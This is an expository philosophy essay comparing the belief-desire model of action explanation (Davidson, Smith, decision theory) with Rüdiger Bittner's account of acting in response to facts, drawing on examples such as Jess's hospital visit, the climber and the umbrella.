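# Can action be explained without beliefs? The belief-desire model and Bittner's alternative

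## What an explanation of an action is asked to do

The belief-desire model explains an action done for a reason by two states of the person's mind: a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. If Jess goes to the hospital, for example, the model says that she goes because she wants to reassure her father and believes that a visit will reassure him. The philosopher Rüdiger Bittner (2001) rejects the model in *Doing Things for Reasons*. On his account, Jess's reason would be something outside her mind, the fact that her father is in intensive care, and she goes to the hospital in response to it. Stephen Turner (2018), in *The Belief-Desire Model of Action Explanation Reconsidered*, takes up Bittner's proposal, interprets it as saying that agents select their reasons, and asks how such an account can handle people who act on a mistake. Turner regards the belief-desire model as deeply ingrained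 in several disciplines and thinks that it may be a product of one culture.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives four answers to the question of why Jess went to the hospital. She went to reassure her father (a purpose), because she always goes on Tuesdays (a habit), because she is a dutiful daughter (a character trait), or because her father was in intensive care (a fact about the world). One could add that she wanted to be with him, or that she believed he was very ill. These may all be true of the same visit, and each makes it intelligible to an outsider who already takes a certain amount for granted about daughters and hospitals.

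These explanations suit different purposes. Knowing Jess's habit helps most in predicting whether she will be there next week, but someone who wants to know what Jess saw in favor of going needs to hear about her father. Donald Davidson, the American philosopher whose 1963 paper gave the belief-desire model its best-known form, said that the second kind of explanation "rationalizes" the action. By this he meant that it brings out "something the agent saw, or thought he saw, in his action", not that it makes excuses. Bittner and the defenders of the belief-desire model disagree about this kind of explanation, and much less about explanations that cite habits or traits.

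### Three kinds of reason

Part of the difficulty is that philosophers use the word "reason" for at least three things. These are hard to tell apart in Jess's case, since her father's condition may well be a reason in every sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised 2024) distinguishes them using Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him, falsely, that she has been unfaithful.

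A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. Othello has no normative reason to kill Desdemona, because she is faithful to him. This is true whether or not infidelity could ever count in favour of murder.

A *motivating reason* is the consideration in light of which someone acts. Othello's is that Desdemona has been unfaithful. He broods on this, and he would give it as his reason if asked. It is false, so philosophers call it a "putative" fact, meaning something the agent takes for a fact.

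An *explanatory reason* is whatever explains why the action happened, whether or not the agent acted in the light of it. The fact that Othello believes Desdemona is unfaithful is an explanatory reason for his killing her, even though she is faithful. His jealousy also helps to explain the killing, but he does not see it as a point in favour of killing her.

The motivating reason and the explanatory reason can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. In a second case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John finds out that Peter has betrayed him and punches Peter. The betrayal motivates John, and it is a fact about Peter. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, and it is a fact about John. Philosophers disagree about whether the betrayal can also explain the punch without any mention of what John knows.

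"Motivating reason" is a semi-technical term that excludes goals, cravings and fits of anger, which motivate people in the everyday sense but are not considerations that the agent weighs. Stephen Darwall noticed that Jonathan Dancy and Michael Smith use the term differently. Dancy, a leading critic of the belief-desire model, means the putative facts in the light of which people act, whereas Smith, a leading defender of the model, means the pair of desire and belief that explains what they do. So Smith can say that motivating reasons are mental states, and Dancy can deny it, without any real disagreement. Dancy's usage is now the common one. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Reasons for Action* also record a much broader sense of "explanatory reason", which covers anything that features in the explanation of anything, so that ice on the road would be an explanatory reason for a skid.

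### Beliefs, desires and dispositions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. Belief in this sense, the one relevant here, need not involve reflection and does not imply doubt, although "I believe the shop is open" sometimes does in ordinary English. A person who sits at a desk with a coffee mug on it normally believes that the mug is there. Othello's conviction is also a belief, and so is Jess's idea of which bus goes to the hospital.

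Desire is familiar to everyone but harder to define in a phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. Typically she will make herself a cup. If she does not, she will feel the urge to, find the thought of tea pleasant, and keep thinking about it. Philosophers often group desire with related states, such as wishing, preferring and having a goal, and call them *pro-attitudes*. Davidson defined this class very broadly, to include valuing something, feeling obliged to do it, and everything else that inclines a person towards an action.

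The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sets out a common view on which belief and desire differ in the direction in which each has to fit the world. A belief ought to match how things are. If Jess believes that her father is on the third floor and he is on the fourth, her belief is false and she should give it up. If she wants him home and he is still in hospital, her desire is unsatisfied, but it is not false and does not need correcting. The world would have to change to match the desire.

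The remaining notion is a *disposition*, a tendency to do a certain thing in certain circumstances. Someone can have a disposition without acting on it. Janet, in another example from the entry on desire, craves a yellow mango, but there are none in the house and she is not willing to go to the shop. She is not trying to get a mango, but she has the disposition to get one, and would if it were less trouble.

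On the most widely held theory, to desire something is just to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories centre on pleasure or on something's appearing good. Philosophers are similarly divided about belief, and this division will matter a good deal for Turner's proposal. On the *representational* view, believing something involves having a representation of it in the mind. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for some days, and then tells his daughter when a video about molluscs comes on. On this view, his memory kept a representation of the fact in the meantime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view. *Dispositionalists* hold that the pattern of actual and possible behaviour makes something a belief, and that the internal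 mechanism is incidental. Their stock example is Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft and becomes an American tax lawyer. If he files his clients' returns on time, year after year, it seems natural to grant that he believes they are due on 15 April, whatever is inside his head.

*Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (1998) briefly defines believing something as having a disposition to behave as if it were true. This short definition leaves out how many tendencies a single belief involves. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge, which involves many tendencies, including a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. It compares beliefs with personality traits because nobody could list all the tendencies that either involves, such as everything that a smart person tends to think and do.

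The dispositional definitions of belief and desire also depend on each other. The definition of desire just given contains the word "believes", and the fuller definition of belief in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* mentions desires: to believe that *p* is to have a disposition to behave in ways that would, other things being equal, maximise the expected satisfaction of one's desires in a world where *p* is true. What Janet does to get a mango depends on where she believes mangoes are, and how that belief affects her behaviour depends on whether she wants one.

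### Mental states or facts about the world

*Psychologism* is the view that the reasons for which people act are mental states, or facts about mental states. If Joe is running because he is late, a believer in psychologism may say that Joe's reason is his belief that he is late, which is a mental state, or the fact *that he believes* he is late. The difference between these versions is small for most purposes. *Non-psychologism* is the view that the reasons for which people act are normally what they believe or know about the world. On this view, Joe's reason is that he is late.

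The word "normally" is there because people sometimes act on facts about their own minds. For example, a man with the fixed idea that the Security Services are pursuing him goes to his doctor because he has begun to suspect that the idea is a symptom. His reason for going is a fact about what he believes. If he had acted on the pursuit itself, he would presumably have gone into hiding. Non-psychologists can accept such cases while denying that all action is like this.

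Psychologism about motivating reasons was the dominant view until about 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls it a minority view and lists Bittner among its opponents. This change leaves open whether an action can be explained without beliefs. A philosopher can hold that something about Desdemona moved Othello and still insist that nobody can explain the murder without citing what Othello believed.

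### Where belief comes in

Asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton is said to have answered, "Because that's where the money is." The review of Bittner's *Doing Things for Reasons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews begins with this joke and offers two readings of it. It may be funny because Sutton has explained almost nothing, or because he has explained his conduct so completely that the joke is on whoever asked. Philosophers have mostly treated his answer as an abbreviation. They suppose he means that he wants money badly enough to run great risks for it, and that he believes banks have plenty of it. Bittner thinks they are too quick to paraphrase.

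The same choice arises with Jess. Everyone agrees that her father's being in intensive care could not be her reason for going if she had no inkling of it, but the role of her knowing or believing it is less clear. It may be *part of what explains* the visit, so that "because her father was in intensive care" is short for something longer. It may, as Dancy suggests, be only an *enabling condition*, something that has to be in place before the fact about her father can explain the visit. The road to the hospital has to be open too, but nobody gives that as the reason she went. Or belief may be *dispensable*, and a description of how Jess responds to things in her surroundings could serve every purpose for which people ordinarily use the word.

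Different actions may call for different kinds of explanation. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill observes that philosophers who explain actions by impersonal facts and philosophers who explain them by mental states usually see each other as rivals. He thinks they are describing different models of explanation, neither of which fits every case. In *Pleasure and Desire*, which presents part of a 2025 book, Carruthers assesses the belief-desire model, which he calls the standard model. He thinks much of its picture of decision-making is right, but complains that it overlooks the part that pleasure and displeasure play in nearly every decision.

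An opponent of the belief-desire model might be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse. The sentence "Jess believes that her father is in intensive care" can serve as an example.

One claim is that *beliefs do not exist*, so the sentence is never strictly true, however useful people find it. This is a radical position, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges some controversy over whether beliefs, desires and the like exist.

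A much milder claim is that *beliefs exist but are not reasons*. The sentence about Jess is true, and we may even need it to explain why she went. But it does not state her reason for going, which concerns her father. Most non-psychologists hold some version of this view.

The claim that *beliefs are dispositions* implies that the sentence about Jess's belief is true and adds an account of what makes it true: Jess would say so if asked, she would be astonished to meet her father in the street, and she has cancelled his newspaper. A dispositionalist therefore thinks that beliefs exist, but may or may not think that they are also reasons.

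Bittner's readers emphasize different claims. Turner presents him as objecting that the belief-desire model appeals to "dubious mental entities", which sounds like the radical claim or something close to it. Willaschek (2005), who reviewed the book in the journal *Philosophische Rundschau*, emphasizes the mild one. On his reading, Bittner accepts that people's desires, aims and expectations help determine what can be a reason for them, but denies that these are themselves the reasons. Turner's own proposal is closest to the claim that beliefs are dispositions, since he wants to broaden the notion of a disposition to cover what people ordinarily call false belief.

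In Bittner's alternative to the belief-desire model, dispositions belong to the agent and are not themselves reasons. One of his everyday examples, which Willaschek repeats, is of a person who takes the rubbish down because it is Wednesday, the day the collectors come. The reason is that it is Wednesday. The person's tendency to deal with the rubbish on Wednesdays is neither a second reason nor the same reason under another name. A neighbour on the same staircase may know what day it is and still leave the bags where they are, because the two have different dispositions even though it is Wednesday for both. So when Turner stretches the notion of a disposition to include error, he is expanding the description of the agent.

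## How the belief-desire model explains an action

When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers thought that a reason for acting could not be a cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". These philosophers accepted that the sentence explains why Gilbert knelt, but denied that it does so by citing his decision as a cause. Davidson was mainly responsible for ending that consensus. In 2018 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still described the causal view of such explanations as dominant.

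### The primary reason

Davidson begins by asking how a reason relates to an action when the reason explains the action by giving the agent's own reason for doing it. Hieronymi (2011) starts from the same question in *Reasons for Action*. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, divides Davidson's answer into a claim about what such a reason consists of and a claim that the reason causes the action.

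Suppose a woman comes home after dark and flips a switch to light up the room. On Davidson's account, her reason consists of a pro-attitude towards actions that light up the room and a belief that flipping this switch is such an action. Davidson called the combination her *primary reason*. Ferrero, in *Intention*, points out that only the belief refers to the particular action. Lighting a candle would satisfy her desire just as well, so the desire alone doesn't determine what she will do. The belief isn't enough to make her act either, since plenty of people know what a switch does and leave it alone.

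In conversation, people usually explain an action by mentioning either the belief or the desire and letting the listener infer the other. Someone asked why they flipped a switch might give the desire ("I wanted some light") or the belief ("it works the ceiling lamp"). The remark attributed to Willie Sutton, that he robbed banks "because that's where the money is," gives only the belief, and the listener infers that he wanted money.

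Feeling obliged to do something counts as a pro-attitude, so the model does not imply that people always do what they feel like doing. Esterhazy's *Reasons for Action* (2014) quotes Davidson's list of pro-attitudes, which includes even aesthetic principles, economic prejudices and social conventions. Because the category is so broad, saying that someone had a pro-attitude towards an action tells us very little until we specify which attitude it was.

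Davidson's main support for the first claim comes from a further detail of the example. Unknown to the woman, there is a prowler outside, and the light alerts him that she is home. Davidson held that she performs only one action, a movement of her finger, which can be truly described as flipping the switch, turning on the light, or alerting the prowler. She acts intentionally under some of these descriptions but not others, and the difference seems to depend on what she wanted and believed. She wanted light and thought the switch would provide it, but she had no idea there was anyone to alert.

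Some descriptions are harder to classify. Ferrero imagines an electrician who flips the switch only to test the circuit. She foresees that the bulb will light up the room but does not care whether it does. Lighting up the room is not part of her primary reason, yet it is hardly accidental in the way that alerting the prowler was. Failed actions are also difficult. If the bulb has burnt out, the woman has not lit up the room, so she cannot have done so intentionally, though she has still flipped the switch intentionally. If the switch is stuck, she has not even flipped it. Ferrero suggests that what she does intentionally in that case is move her finger, which would be a *primitive* action, one she does not perform by doing something else.

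The two components also serve as premises of an argument. From "any act of mine that lights up the room has something desirable about it" and "this act will light up the room", it follows that this act has something desirable about it. The conclusion is deliberately weak. Flipping the switch can have something desirable about it without being the best thing to do, or even worth doing, because there may be a sleeping child in the room. Davidson called this justification "anemic" because it shows only that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view. He did not think that the woman recites the argument to herself. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, counts this as an advantage of the model, because people often act for reasons without any conscious reasoning beforehand.

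### Why the reason has to be a cause

A belief and a desire can make an action look sensible without being the reason the person did it. Suppose Jess wants to reassure her father but also wants to get out of dinner with her cousins, and knows that a visit to the hospital would be a perfect excuse. Both pairs of attitudes count in favour of going, and she has both when she sets out, but she may still have gone only for her father's sake.

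Davidson asked what could make this true. The logical fit between attitudes and action cannot, because both pairs of attitudes fit the visit. The agent must also have "performed the action because he had the reason", and Davidson argued that this "because" must be causal. On this account, Jess's wish to reassure her father caused the visit and her wish to avoid the dinner did not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* also gives as his central argument the claim that only a causal account can identify which of someone's many reasons she acted on.

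Davidson's opponents had offered other accounts of the "because". Some said that giving a reason redescribes the action or places it in a wider pattern. But Jess's visit fits two patterns, that of a devoted daughter and that of a woman who dodges her relatives, and they had to show which one explains it. Speaks observes that Davidson's argument rests largely on the absence of any good alternative, so supplying one would weaken it. Carl Ginet, for instance, has proposed that the intention accompanying an action settles which reason the agent acts on, whether or not that intention causes anything. If Jess goes to the hospital intending her visit to reassure her father, that is her reason. A causalist, who thinks that explanations by reasons are causal, will ask why Jess couldn't have that intention and still go for another reason.

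Davidson also answered two objections that had made the causal view unpopular. The first was that a cause must be distinct from its effect, whereas a reason and an action are connected by their descriptions. Davidson replied that two things can be distinct even if their descriptions are connected. A patient can describe her pain as "the pain that the dentist's drilling caused", but the drilling and the pain are still two events. The second objection was that people can usually say why they did something without looking for evidence, which is not how they normally find out about causes. Davidson answered that nobody had shown this to be incompatible with reasons being causes. That seems right, but Speaks complains that it doesn't explain how people come by this knowledge.

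A third worry is that beliefs and desires are states, which may last for years, while an action happens at a particular time. Davidson thought that only events cause things, so strictly speaking the cause of an action is the onset of a state. The woman may have a standing preference for well-lit rooms, but her finger moves because she comes in and notices that it is dark. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar distinction by Fred Dretske, who calls long-lasting attitudes "structuring causes" and the events that set them off "triggering causes". For example, a lasting desire to drink when thirsty, along with a belief about where the drinks are, is a structuring cause, and becoming thirsty is the triggering cause.

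### The climber who lets go

In a later essay, "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson described a case that challenges his own account. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. The climber did not choose to let go or do so intentionally, even though his want and belief together caused him to let go.

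Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Speaks notes that Davidson's 1963 account gave only a necessary condition for acting intentionally, namely that a matching belief and pro-attitude cause the action. The case does not refute this, because Davidson had not claimed that every movement caused by such a pair is intentional. But anyone who wants to use the model to say what acting for a reason *is*, and not merely what it requires, has to add that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", and then explain what that means.

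Davidson despaired of explaining how beliefs and desires must cause an action to count as the reasons for it. According to Ferrero, this was not a problem for him, because he never expected to define reasons in purely causal terms. Someone who thinks reasons are causes can also draw a comparison with perception. To see a vase, a person must have an experience that the vase causes in the right way, and philosophers can accept this while leaving scientists to work out what the right way is. Speaks asks whether this reply concedes too much. Davidson complained that his opponents left the "because" in explanations of action unexplained, and "because, in the right way" may be nearly as obscure.

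More ambitious replies try to explain what goes wrong in the climber's case, and one of them appeals to guidance. When someone lowers a partner on purpose, her attitudes control the movement throughout, so that she tightens her grip if the rope runs too fast. Nothing controls the climber's slackening hands in this way. For actions that people perform by doing something else, the reply requires that events follow the agent's plan. Suppose the woman flips the switch and the bulb is dead, but the click startles her flatmate into turning on a lamp. Her belief and desire have caused the room to light up, but not according to plan. The reply is plausible, but some critics argue that if guidance distinguishes an action from a spasm, then guidance may be enough without the mental causes, which is a conclusion causalists do not want.

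For Brewer, the problem is that although the climber's belief and desire give him a reason to let go, the fact that they do so plays no part in loosening his grip. An equally frightening thought, such as that the man below is about to be badly hurt, might also have loosened it, even though it would have given him no reason to let go. What the woman does, by contrast, depends on what her beliefs and desires give her reason to do. If she had believed that a different switch worked the lamp, she would have reached for that one.

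### Why a desire has to be there

Davidson's examples make it plausible that a belief and a pro-attitude are both present when someone acts for a reason, but they do not show that both must be. Perhaps a belief alone, such as the belief that a stranger needs help, could sometimes move a person. Michael Smith has argued that it could not. His precise thesis, in Smith (2009), *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, is that something is a motivating reason for a person to do A if and only if it consists of a desire to do B and a belief that by doing A she would do B. He calls this the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume. "Motivating reason" has Smith's sense here, not Dancy's.

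His argument relies on beliefs and desires having different directions of fit. The idea goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts her illustration. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what the man puts in his basket. If the detective's list does not match the basket, he should correct the list, but if the shopper's list does not match, he should change what is in the basket.

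Smith replaces the metaphor of fit with a description of what the two states tend to do. Suppose someone believes that there is milk in the fridge, opens the door, and sees that there is none. Her belief will tend to disappear. If she *wants* there to be milk in the fridge, the same sight will tend to leave her desire in place, and the desire will dispose her to go and buy some. The argument then has three steps:

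1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit, since someone with a goal tries to change the world when it does not match.
3. A state that the world has to fit is a desire.

It follows that nobody has a motivating reason without a desire. A belief that a stranger needs help may guide where someone goes and what they bring, but on this argument it cannot give them the aim of helping.

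Critics have attacked the last step in two ways. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare discuss the possibility of "besires", single states that resemble both beliefs and desires. Moral judgments are the usual candidate. Someone who judges that they ought to help seems both to take something to be true and to be inclined to help. Smith thinks such a state is incoherent because the same perception would have to make it both fade and persist. But the two directions of fit can concern different things. The judgment has to fit the facts about what the person ought to do, and what the person does has to fit the judgment. Seeing that nobody has helped yet is therefore no evidence that the judgment is false.

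The same notes also discuss intentions. Like a desire, an intention to go to Leeds on Friday motivates a person, and the world has to fit it. But people can control their intentions in a way they can't control their desires, and having an intention feels different from having a desire. In 1963 Davidson denied that intentions were distinct mental states, and treated talk of someone's intention as a way of referring to her primary reason. By 1978 he had reversed his position, partly because people can intend to do something long before they do it. Smith can answer that "desire" in his argument covers intentions too, as "pro-attitude" did for Davidson. That protects his conclusion but makes it less striking, since it then amounts to saying that people who act for reasons have some goal-directed state or other.

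The account of what beliefs and desires tend to do also faces difficulties. A person who knows that two lines are the same length goes on believing it even when an optical illusion makes them look unequal, while some desires disappear as soon as people see that they will not get what they want. Smith speaks only of tendencies, so a few exceptions do not refute him, but they suggest that the two kinds of state are less cleanly separated than the two lists.

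The model does not require people to think about their desires when they decide what to do. Schlosser describes Mona, who is considering a weekend in Paris. She gives weight to the fact that she has never been there and to an exhibition at the Louvre, but not to her own desire to go. A defender of the model can accept this and say that the desire works in the background, explaining why these facts about Paris matter to her. Schlosser regards this as the most plausible version of the model, but he does not think it shows that taking something as a reason is nothing more than having a desire.

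### What would have happened otherwise

If the woman's belief and desire explain why she flipped the switch, we should be able to say what she would have done had they been different. If she had wanted the room dark, she would have left the switch alone. If she had thought the switch worked the extractor fan, she would have looked for another one. The model also implies that she would have flipped the switch even if there had been no prowler, and even if the bulb had been dead, provided she did not know it was dead. Defenders of the model cite her belief about the lamp rather than the lamp itself mainly because her action depends on what she believes, whether or not the belief is true.

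Such claims need some care when a person has a second reason that could have led to the same action. Jess went to the hospital to reassure her father, but without that reason she might still have gone, to escape dinner with her cousins. So it would be wrong to say that she would otherwise have stayed at home. Her visit would probably have differed in its details, though. If she had only been avoiding the dinner, she could have left the hospital once it was over, however her father was feeling.

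Other desires can also interfere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on propositional attitudes describes someone who is thirsty, wants a drink, knows where to get one, and stays on the couch. The natural explanation is that some other desire is stronger. But if the only evidence for the stronger desire is that the person stayed on the couch, this explains nothing, because one could say the same about anybody who failed to do anything. To avoid this circularity, one needs to know how strong the desires are before seeing what the person does.

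### Putting numbers on belief and desire

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, offers a way of measuring them. It replaces the belief with a *probability*, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the agent takes something to be, and the desire with a *utility*, a number for how much she values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum, over all the ways things might turn out, of the probability of each multiplied by its utility:

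EU(action) = Σ probability(state) × utility(action in that state)

On this version of the model, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, but she need not calculate it in her head.

A woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 8 to her whatever the weather, because it keeps her dry but is a nuisance to carry. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. She puts the probability of rain at 0.3, so the expected utility of leaving it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. This is less than 8, so she takes the umbrella.

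A second woman thinks rain is much less likely, with a probability of 0.1, but she hates getting wet and gives it a utility of −20. Everything else is the same. Her expected utility of leaving the umbrella is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so she also takes it, and by the same margin.

An observer would see both of them leave the house with an umbrella. One thinks rain fairly likely but does not much mind getting wet, while the other thinks rain unlikely but dreads getting wet. If *p* is the probability of rain and *w* the value of getting wet, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella behind is 10 − *p*(10 − *w*), so an agent with these values for the other outcomes takes it whenever *p*(10 − *w*) is greater than 2. Infinitely many pairs of *p* and *w* satisfy this condition. An observer can therefore infer from the choice that the agent's probability of rain and dislike of getting wet are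 jointly large enough, but not how much each contributes. The same problem arises in inferring an artificial agent's goals from its policy, the rule by which it turns observations into actions.

A second choice can distinguish the two women if it depends on how likely they think rain is and not on how much they dislike it. Suppose each can bet either on rain or on drawing a red ball from a bag in which 20 of the 100 balls are red, with the same small prize for winning either bet. The first woman should bet on rain, because she gives it a probability of 0.3 and the red ball only 0.2, while the second should bet on the ball, because she gives rain only 0.1. Varying the number of red balls would narrow down each woman's probability of rain further. Once that is known, her decisions about umbrellas reveal something about how much she minds getting wet.

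The method assumes that each woman wants the prize, and wants it equally on wet and dry days. If the prize were a voucher for an outdoor swimming pool, the second woman might prefer to bet on the ball even if she thought rain very likely. Measuring belief with the bet therefore still requires an assumption about desire, but a weaker and more plausible one than the umbrella alone would require.

### The best case for the model

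The model's strength is that people can use it to make predictions once they have some idea of the components. The two probabilities and the two values for getting wet combine in four ways, and taking the umbrella is worth 8 in all of them.

| | Getting wet is worth 0 | Getting wet is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain has probability 0.3** | Leaving it is worth 7; she takes it | Leaving it is worth 1; she takes it |
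| **Rain has probability 0.1** | Leaving it is worth 9; she leaves it | Leaving it is worth 7; she takes it |

The two women in the example are in the top left and bottom right cells. The other cells contain predictions about what they would do if one thing changed. If the first woman hears a forecast that lowers her probability of rain to 0.1, and nothing else changes, she will leave the umbrella at home. If she hears the same forecast while wearing a suede jacket, which makes getting wet worth −20, she will take the umbrella. We can predict this without having seen her in that jacket before.

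The same belief can also help explain different actions. A woman who comes to think that it will rain may take an umbrella, bring in the washing and leave the tomatoes unwatered. These actions involve different movements and serve different desires, but her new belief helps explain them all. The desire can also change while the belief stays the same. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party that evening, so we predict that he will stay away. If he wanted to make up with her instead, the same news would be a reason to expect him there.

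The predictions assume that one component can change while the rest stay fixed, which is not always possible. News of a violent storm may make a person think rain is more likely and also make being caught in it seem worse. Someone who has just decided to stay in may begin to find the party less attractive. In such cases an observer needs further evidence about what has changed. An observer who freely adjusts the belief and the desire after the event can make almost any action fit the model.

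When a person's beliefs and desires stay reasonably stable, a record of her past actions is a poor substitute for knowing them. The record might show that she usually carries an umbrella in November, but not what she will do with the washing when the forecast changes. Bittner denies that beliefs and desires move people to act, but anyone who agrees with him still has to explain why one piece of news about the weather can change so many of a person's actions at once, and why the changes depend on what she wants.

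## The case against beliefs and desires as what moves people

Bittner's first complaint about the belief-desire model is that nobody has shown it to hold in every case. It fits a woman who flips a switch to light up a room, but it does not follow that whenever people act for a reason, they act from a desire for some end and a belief about how to achieve it. According to Robert Pippin's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bittner finds no argument for the general claim in Davidson. He credits Smith with trying to give one but does not think Smith succeeds, and he suspects that the model has become a dogma.

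### Pacing, shopping and drinking juice

When somebody asks John why he is pacing the floor, he says, "Because I'm nervous." To make this fit the belief-desire model, we would have to suppose that John wants to calm down and believes that pacing will calm him. But he may have no thought of calming down, and he may not believe that pacing helps. Bittner thinks John means just what he says, that being nervous gives him a reason to pace.

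A defender of the model could reply that John is not pacing for a reason at all. Dancy, quoted in Stout's *Internalising Practical Reasons* (2004), says this about a nervous person who jumps at loud noises. The nervousness explains the jump but is not a reason for it. By contrast, when Dancy has to sing in public, *that he is nervous* is his reason for taking beta-blockers. John's pacing is harder to classify because he could stop if asked, unlike someone jumping at a noise, but he does not seem to see any point in it. Bittner's opponents could also point out that nervousness is a state of John's mind, so even if he needs no desire and no belief to have a reason, his reason is still something about him.

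A better example for Bittner is a woman who sees a watch she can afford in a shop window, goes in and buys it. Bittner thinks that saying her desire moved her makes it sound as if she had an uncomfortable itch and went into the shop to get rid of it. The availability of an affordable watch explains her action well enough. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* gives a similar account of someone buying a car, whose reasons might be features of the car, such as that it will be fun to drive or that it uses less fuel than the old one.

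But the same paper distinguishes a strong sense of "want", which involves pleasure or preference, from a weak sense in which people want to go to the dentist even though they find the prospect repugnant. In the weak sense, the woman surely wanted the watch. Plenty of other people who could afford it saw it in the window and walked on. Pippin therefore argues that Bittner has to bring desires back into his account as conditions that make the watch relevant to her, even if they are not her reasons for buying it. Bittner accepts something like this. His example supports the claim that her desire is not her reason, but it gives no grounds for leaving the desire out of a full explanation.

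The weak sense of "want" has a drawback, which another of Bittner's cases illustrates. A man finds that killing himself is the only fitting response to his circumstances. Bittner thinks that only someone already committed to the model would insist that this man must have *desired* to die. Davidson could answer that finding a response fitting is itself a pro-attitude, since he defined the term so broadly. That answer protects the model from this example, but it is hard to see what example could then count against the model.

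Smith's argument from direction of fit does not depend on stretching the word in this way, so a critic has to find fault with one of its steps. Several have tried. Willaschek (2005) mentions David Wiggins and John McDowell, who follow Aristotle in holding that seeing a situation correctly can move a reasonable person independently of her desires, and Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, who follow Kant in holding that reasoning can do so. Bittner departs further from the model, because he and Dancy deny that reasons are states of mind at all. Philosophers have continued to defend the model since Bittner wrote. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, answers critics who say that desires and beliefs cannot account for basic facts about intention, such as that people who do something intentionally usually believe they are doing it.

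Bittner's appeal to ordinary speech also works against him in some cases. Willaschek imagines drinking some apple juice because he is thirsty, and someone who drinks from thirst wants to quench it. It would be misleading to say that he drinks because apple juice is available. If a friend asks why he chose apple juice, he can say that it quenches thirst, and if the friend doubts that it does, he can say that he *believes* it does. Both the desire and the belief come up naturally in conversation. Willaschek recommends an "ecumenical" attitude, on which some actions are explained by reasons of Bittner's kind and others by desires and beliefs, depending partly on what the questioner wants to know.

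This is a serious difficulty for Bittner, who defends his account by arguing that it makes the best sense of how people ordinarily think and speak about reasons. He does have a reply about the belief. Willaschek mentions it only after his friend has doubted the fact, and "I believe it does" may hedge a claim about juice rather than report his state of mind. Thirst is a harder case for Bittner, because Willaschek would mention it first.

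### Desires that move nobody

People have many desires they never act on. Someone can spend thirty years wanting to learn Portuguese and never open a grammar book. Bittner infers that merely having a desire cannot explain anything.

Merely having a desire does not explain an action, since people have many desires they never act on. Defenders of the model do not claim otherwise. They explain an action by citing a desire that, together with a belief, caused it. Such a desire can explain an action even if it does not always lead to one, just as striking a dry match explains why it lit even though a damp match may not light when struck. If desires are dispositions, we should expect people not to act on some of them.

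The objection does show that an explanation is incomplete until we know why this desire moved the person when many others did not. But Bittner faces the same question about facts. The woman may have known on Monday that the watch was in the window at a price she could afford, but not bought it until Thursday. If desires that people don't act on show that desires explain nothing, then facts that people know about and ignore should show the same about facts, which Bittner would hardly accept.

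### One state with two jobs

Bittner's most ambitious objection is that the model requires a single state to do two incompatible things. A desire has to set the goal of an action and also get the person moving. These look like different functions, since the finishing line sets the goal of a race but does not make anybody run. A belief has to show the way to the goal and also produce a desire to take that way. Jess's belief that the number 12 bus goes to the hospital gives her information about the bus, but it is not obvious how it could make her want to get on.

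Bittner has a related complaint about the common metaphor of beliefs "steering" an action. What Jess believes is a fact about a bus route, and a fact does not steer anything. Jess steers herself, using what she knows about buses. But that is acting for a reason, which the model was meant to explain. He concludes that "the picture of agency underlying the desire/belief thesis is incoherent."

Willaschek replies that there is an inconsistency only if the two roles are incompatible, and Bittner does not show that they are. Bittner is probably right that nobody has explained how one state could fill both roles, but the combination may still be possible. The dial on a thermostat sets which temperature counts as correct and, through a switch, starts the boiler, and nobody finds this incoherent. Admittedly, we know how a thermostat is wired, and nobody can explain in comparable detail how wanting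 a watch works.

Defenders of the model can also try to show that there were never two jobs to combine. If wanting the watch is a disposition to do whatever she thinks will get it, then the goal is what the disposition tends to bring about, and being moved is the disposition showing itself. Smith's formula contains Jess's desire to reassure her father and her belief that she will do so by taking the bus, but no further desire to take the bus. If the original pair is enough to make her act, her belief about the bus need not produce a desire.

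The answer about belief is stronger than the one about desire. "She went in because she was disposed to do whatever would get her the watch" is coherent, but it explains little beyond what we could tell from seeing her go in.

Willaschek adds that the gap would count heavily against the model only if Bittner's account had no similar gaps. But Bittner also leaves basic notions unexplained, including the difference between a circumstance that is someone's reason and one that is not. Willaschek suspects that finding "response" clearer than "a belief that produces a desire" is a matter of personal preference.

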